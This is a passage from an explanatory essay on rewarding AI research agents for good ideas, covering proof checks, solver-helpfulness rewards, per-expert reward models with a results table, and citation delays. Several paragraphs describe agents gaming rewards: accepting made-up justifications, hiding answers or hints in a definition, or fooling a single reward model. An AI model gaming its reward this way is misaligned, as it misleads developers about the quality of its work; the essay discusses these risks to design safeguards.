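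Agents can also cheat on a weak check. The same work describes a checklist assistant, tested at NeurIPS 2024, that helped authors comply with the rules but accepted made-up justifications. A formal proof is much harder to fake. A correct result can still be worthless, so correctness is most useful as a condition for any reward, with a separate measure to rank the correct ideas.

One way to reward an agent is to test its ideas in experiments and rank them by how well they work, though in the study by Si, Yang and colleagues this reward also led the agent toward simple changes. An idea that nobody can test yet would receive no reward.

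For concepts, a more promising reward is whether an idea helps other agents solve problems. The developer gives a definition or theory to a fixed group of solver models and compares their success with and without it:

reward = success rate with the idea − success rate without it

This measures something that neither a proof checker nor a citation forecast measures, and it takes hours instead of years. But it needs many attempts. If the success rate rises from 30 to 36 percent over 200 independent attempts per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so the gain could easily be chance. With 5,000 attempts per condition, the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

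In a similar experiment, Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, so current models of this kind are too weak for a serious test. Researchers could give a stronger model Turing's 1936 definition of computation and then test it on problems from the following decades. If the definition helped, this would show that the method can detect a concept's value long before its citations arrive.

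The agent could game this reward by hiding answers or general problem-solving hints in its definition. The developer would have to keep the problems secret and compare the definition with an equally long text of ordinary advice. Solvers built on the same model as the agent might also respond to wording that means little to anyone else.

The choice of problems is a harder limitation, because a new concept often matters for raising questions nobody was asking. The EPR argument would probably not have helped anyone solve the standard physics problems of 1935, and nobody was yet asking the question that Bell's theorem later answered.

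### Learning from individual experts

Experts can rate ideas as soon as they have read them, including ideas that nobody can test. But experts often disagree. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which peer reviewers' agreement averaged 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A reward model trained on the average rating would favor ideas that nobody dislikes.

*TIGER* instead trains a separate reward model for each researcher. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. Each reward model learned one rater's preferences. The test measured how often a reward model ranked two new ideas in the same order as a given rater. Guessing would be right about half the time.

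| Reward model trained on ratings by | Right about the first PhD researcher | Right about the second PhD researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Reward models trained on language models' ratings predicted the two people's preferences poorly, and one did slightly worse than guessing. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because these models also received a literature review, and the language models scored separate qualities while the people gave one overall rating. Still, the gap gives developers reason to be cautious about replacing human experts with cheaper AI judges. Models trained on one person's ratings predicted the other's quite well, though two people are too few to show that researchers generally share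 a taste.

The PhD researchers preferred their own trained generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, but both results could be chance. Of the safeguards against gaming, the separate quality judge had a clearer effect than the neutral rewriting. GPT-5.6 Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons with a version that lacked the judge, but in only 45 of 76 with a version that lacked the rewriting. The latter result could also be chance, and Terra may itself be swayed by persuasive wording.

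None of this shows that the preferred ideas are better, and *TIGER* acknowledges that assessing their scientific impact requires carrying them out. Experts can also share a bias. In the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower scores, and separate reward models would each reproduce that bias.

Using a separate reward model for each expert makes it possible to reward an idea that only one expert loves. Suppose three experts rate ideas from −2 to 2. One idea gets 1, 1 and 1, and another gets 2, −1 and −1. The first idea has the higher average, but the second has the highest rating. An idea that most of its field dismisses would have a better chance if the reward were the highest rating. But an agent could then earn a high reward by fooling only one model, and averaging reduces that risk.

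### AI readers and delay

Rewards based on old citation records assume that recognition will take as long as it did in the past, but that may change as agents do more of the reading. An agent that can search every journal in every language could find work that people overlooked, such as Bonsignore's paper on compounds related to drugs against blood clots. It could also notice that a method from one field solves a problem in another, as statisticians might have done sooner with Pearson's 1901 paper. Mao credits Swanson's earlier work with the idea that combining published findings can anticipate later discoveries.

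Van Raan and Winnink suspect that easier access to papers is why five-year sleeps in medicine had become rarer by 2007. But an agent also has to pick out the useful papers from a far larger number of forgotten ones. If it chose what to read by predicted citations, it would skip the neglected papers, and delays could get longer.

Better reading can't supply a missing tool, such as the genetic engineering that made the green fluorescent protein useful. The EPR paper had well-known authors, so finding it was hardly the problem. Its 59 years of neglect included 29 before Bell found a way to test the argument, eight more before the first published experiment, and another 22 before citations took off. An agent that could reason as well as Bell might have shortened the first wait, since devising the test needed no equipment. The other two waits depended on laboratories and on a field that had a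 use for the result.

If agents do improve search, ten-year citation counts will miss less of the work that people once overlooked, but they will still miss ideas that need a tool that won't exist for thirty years.
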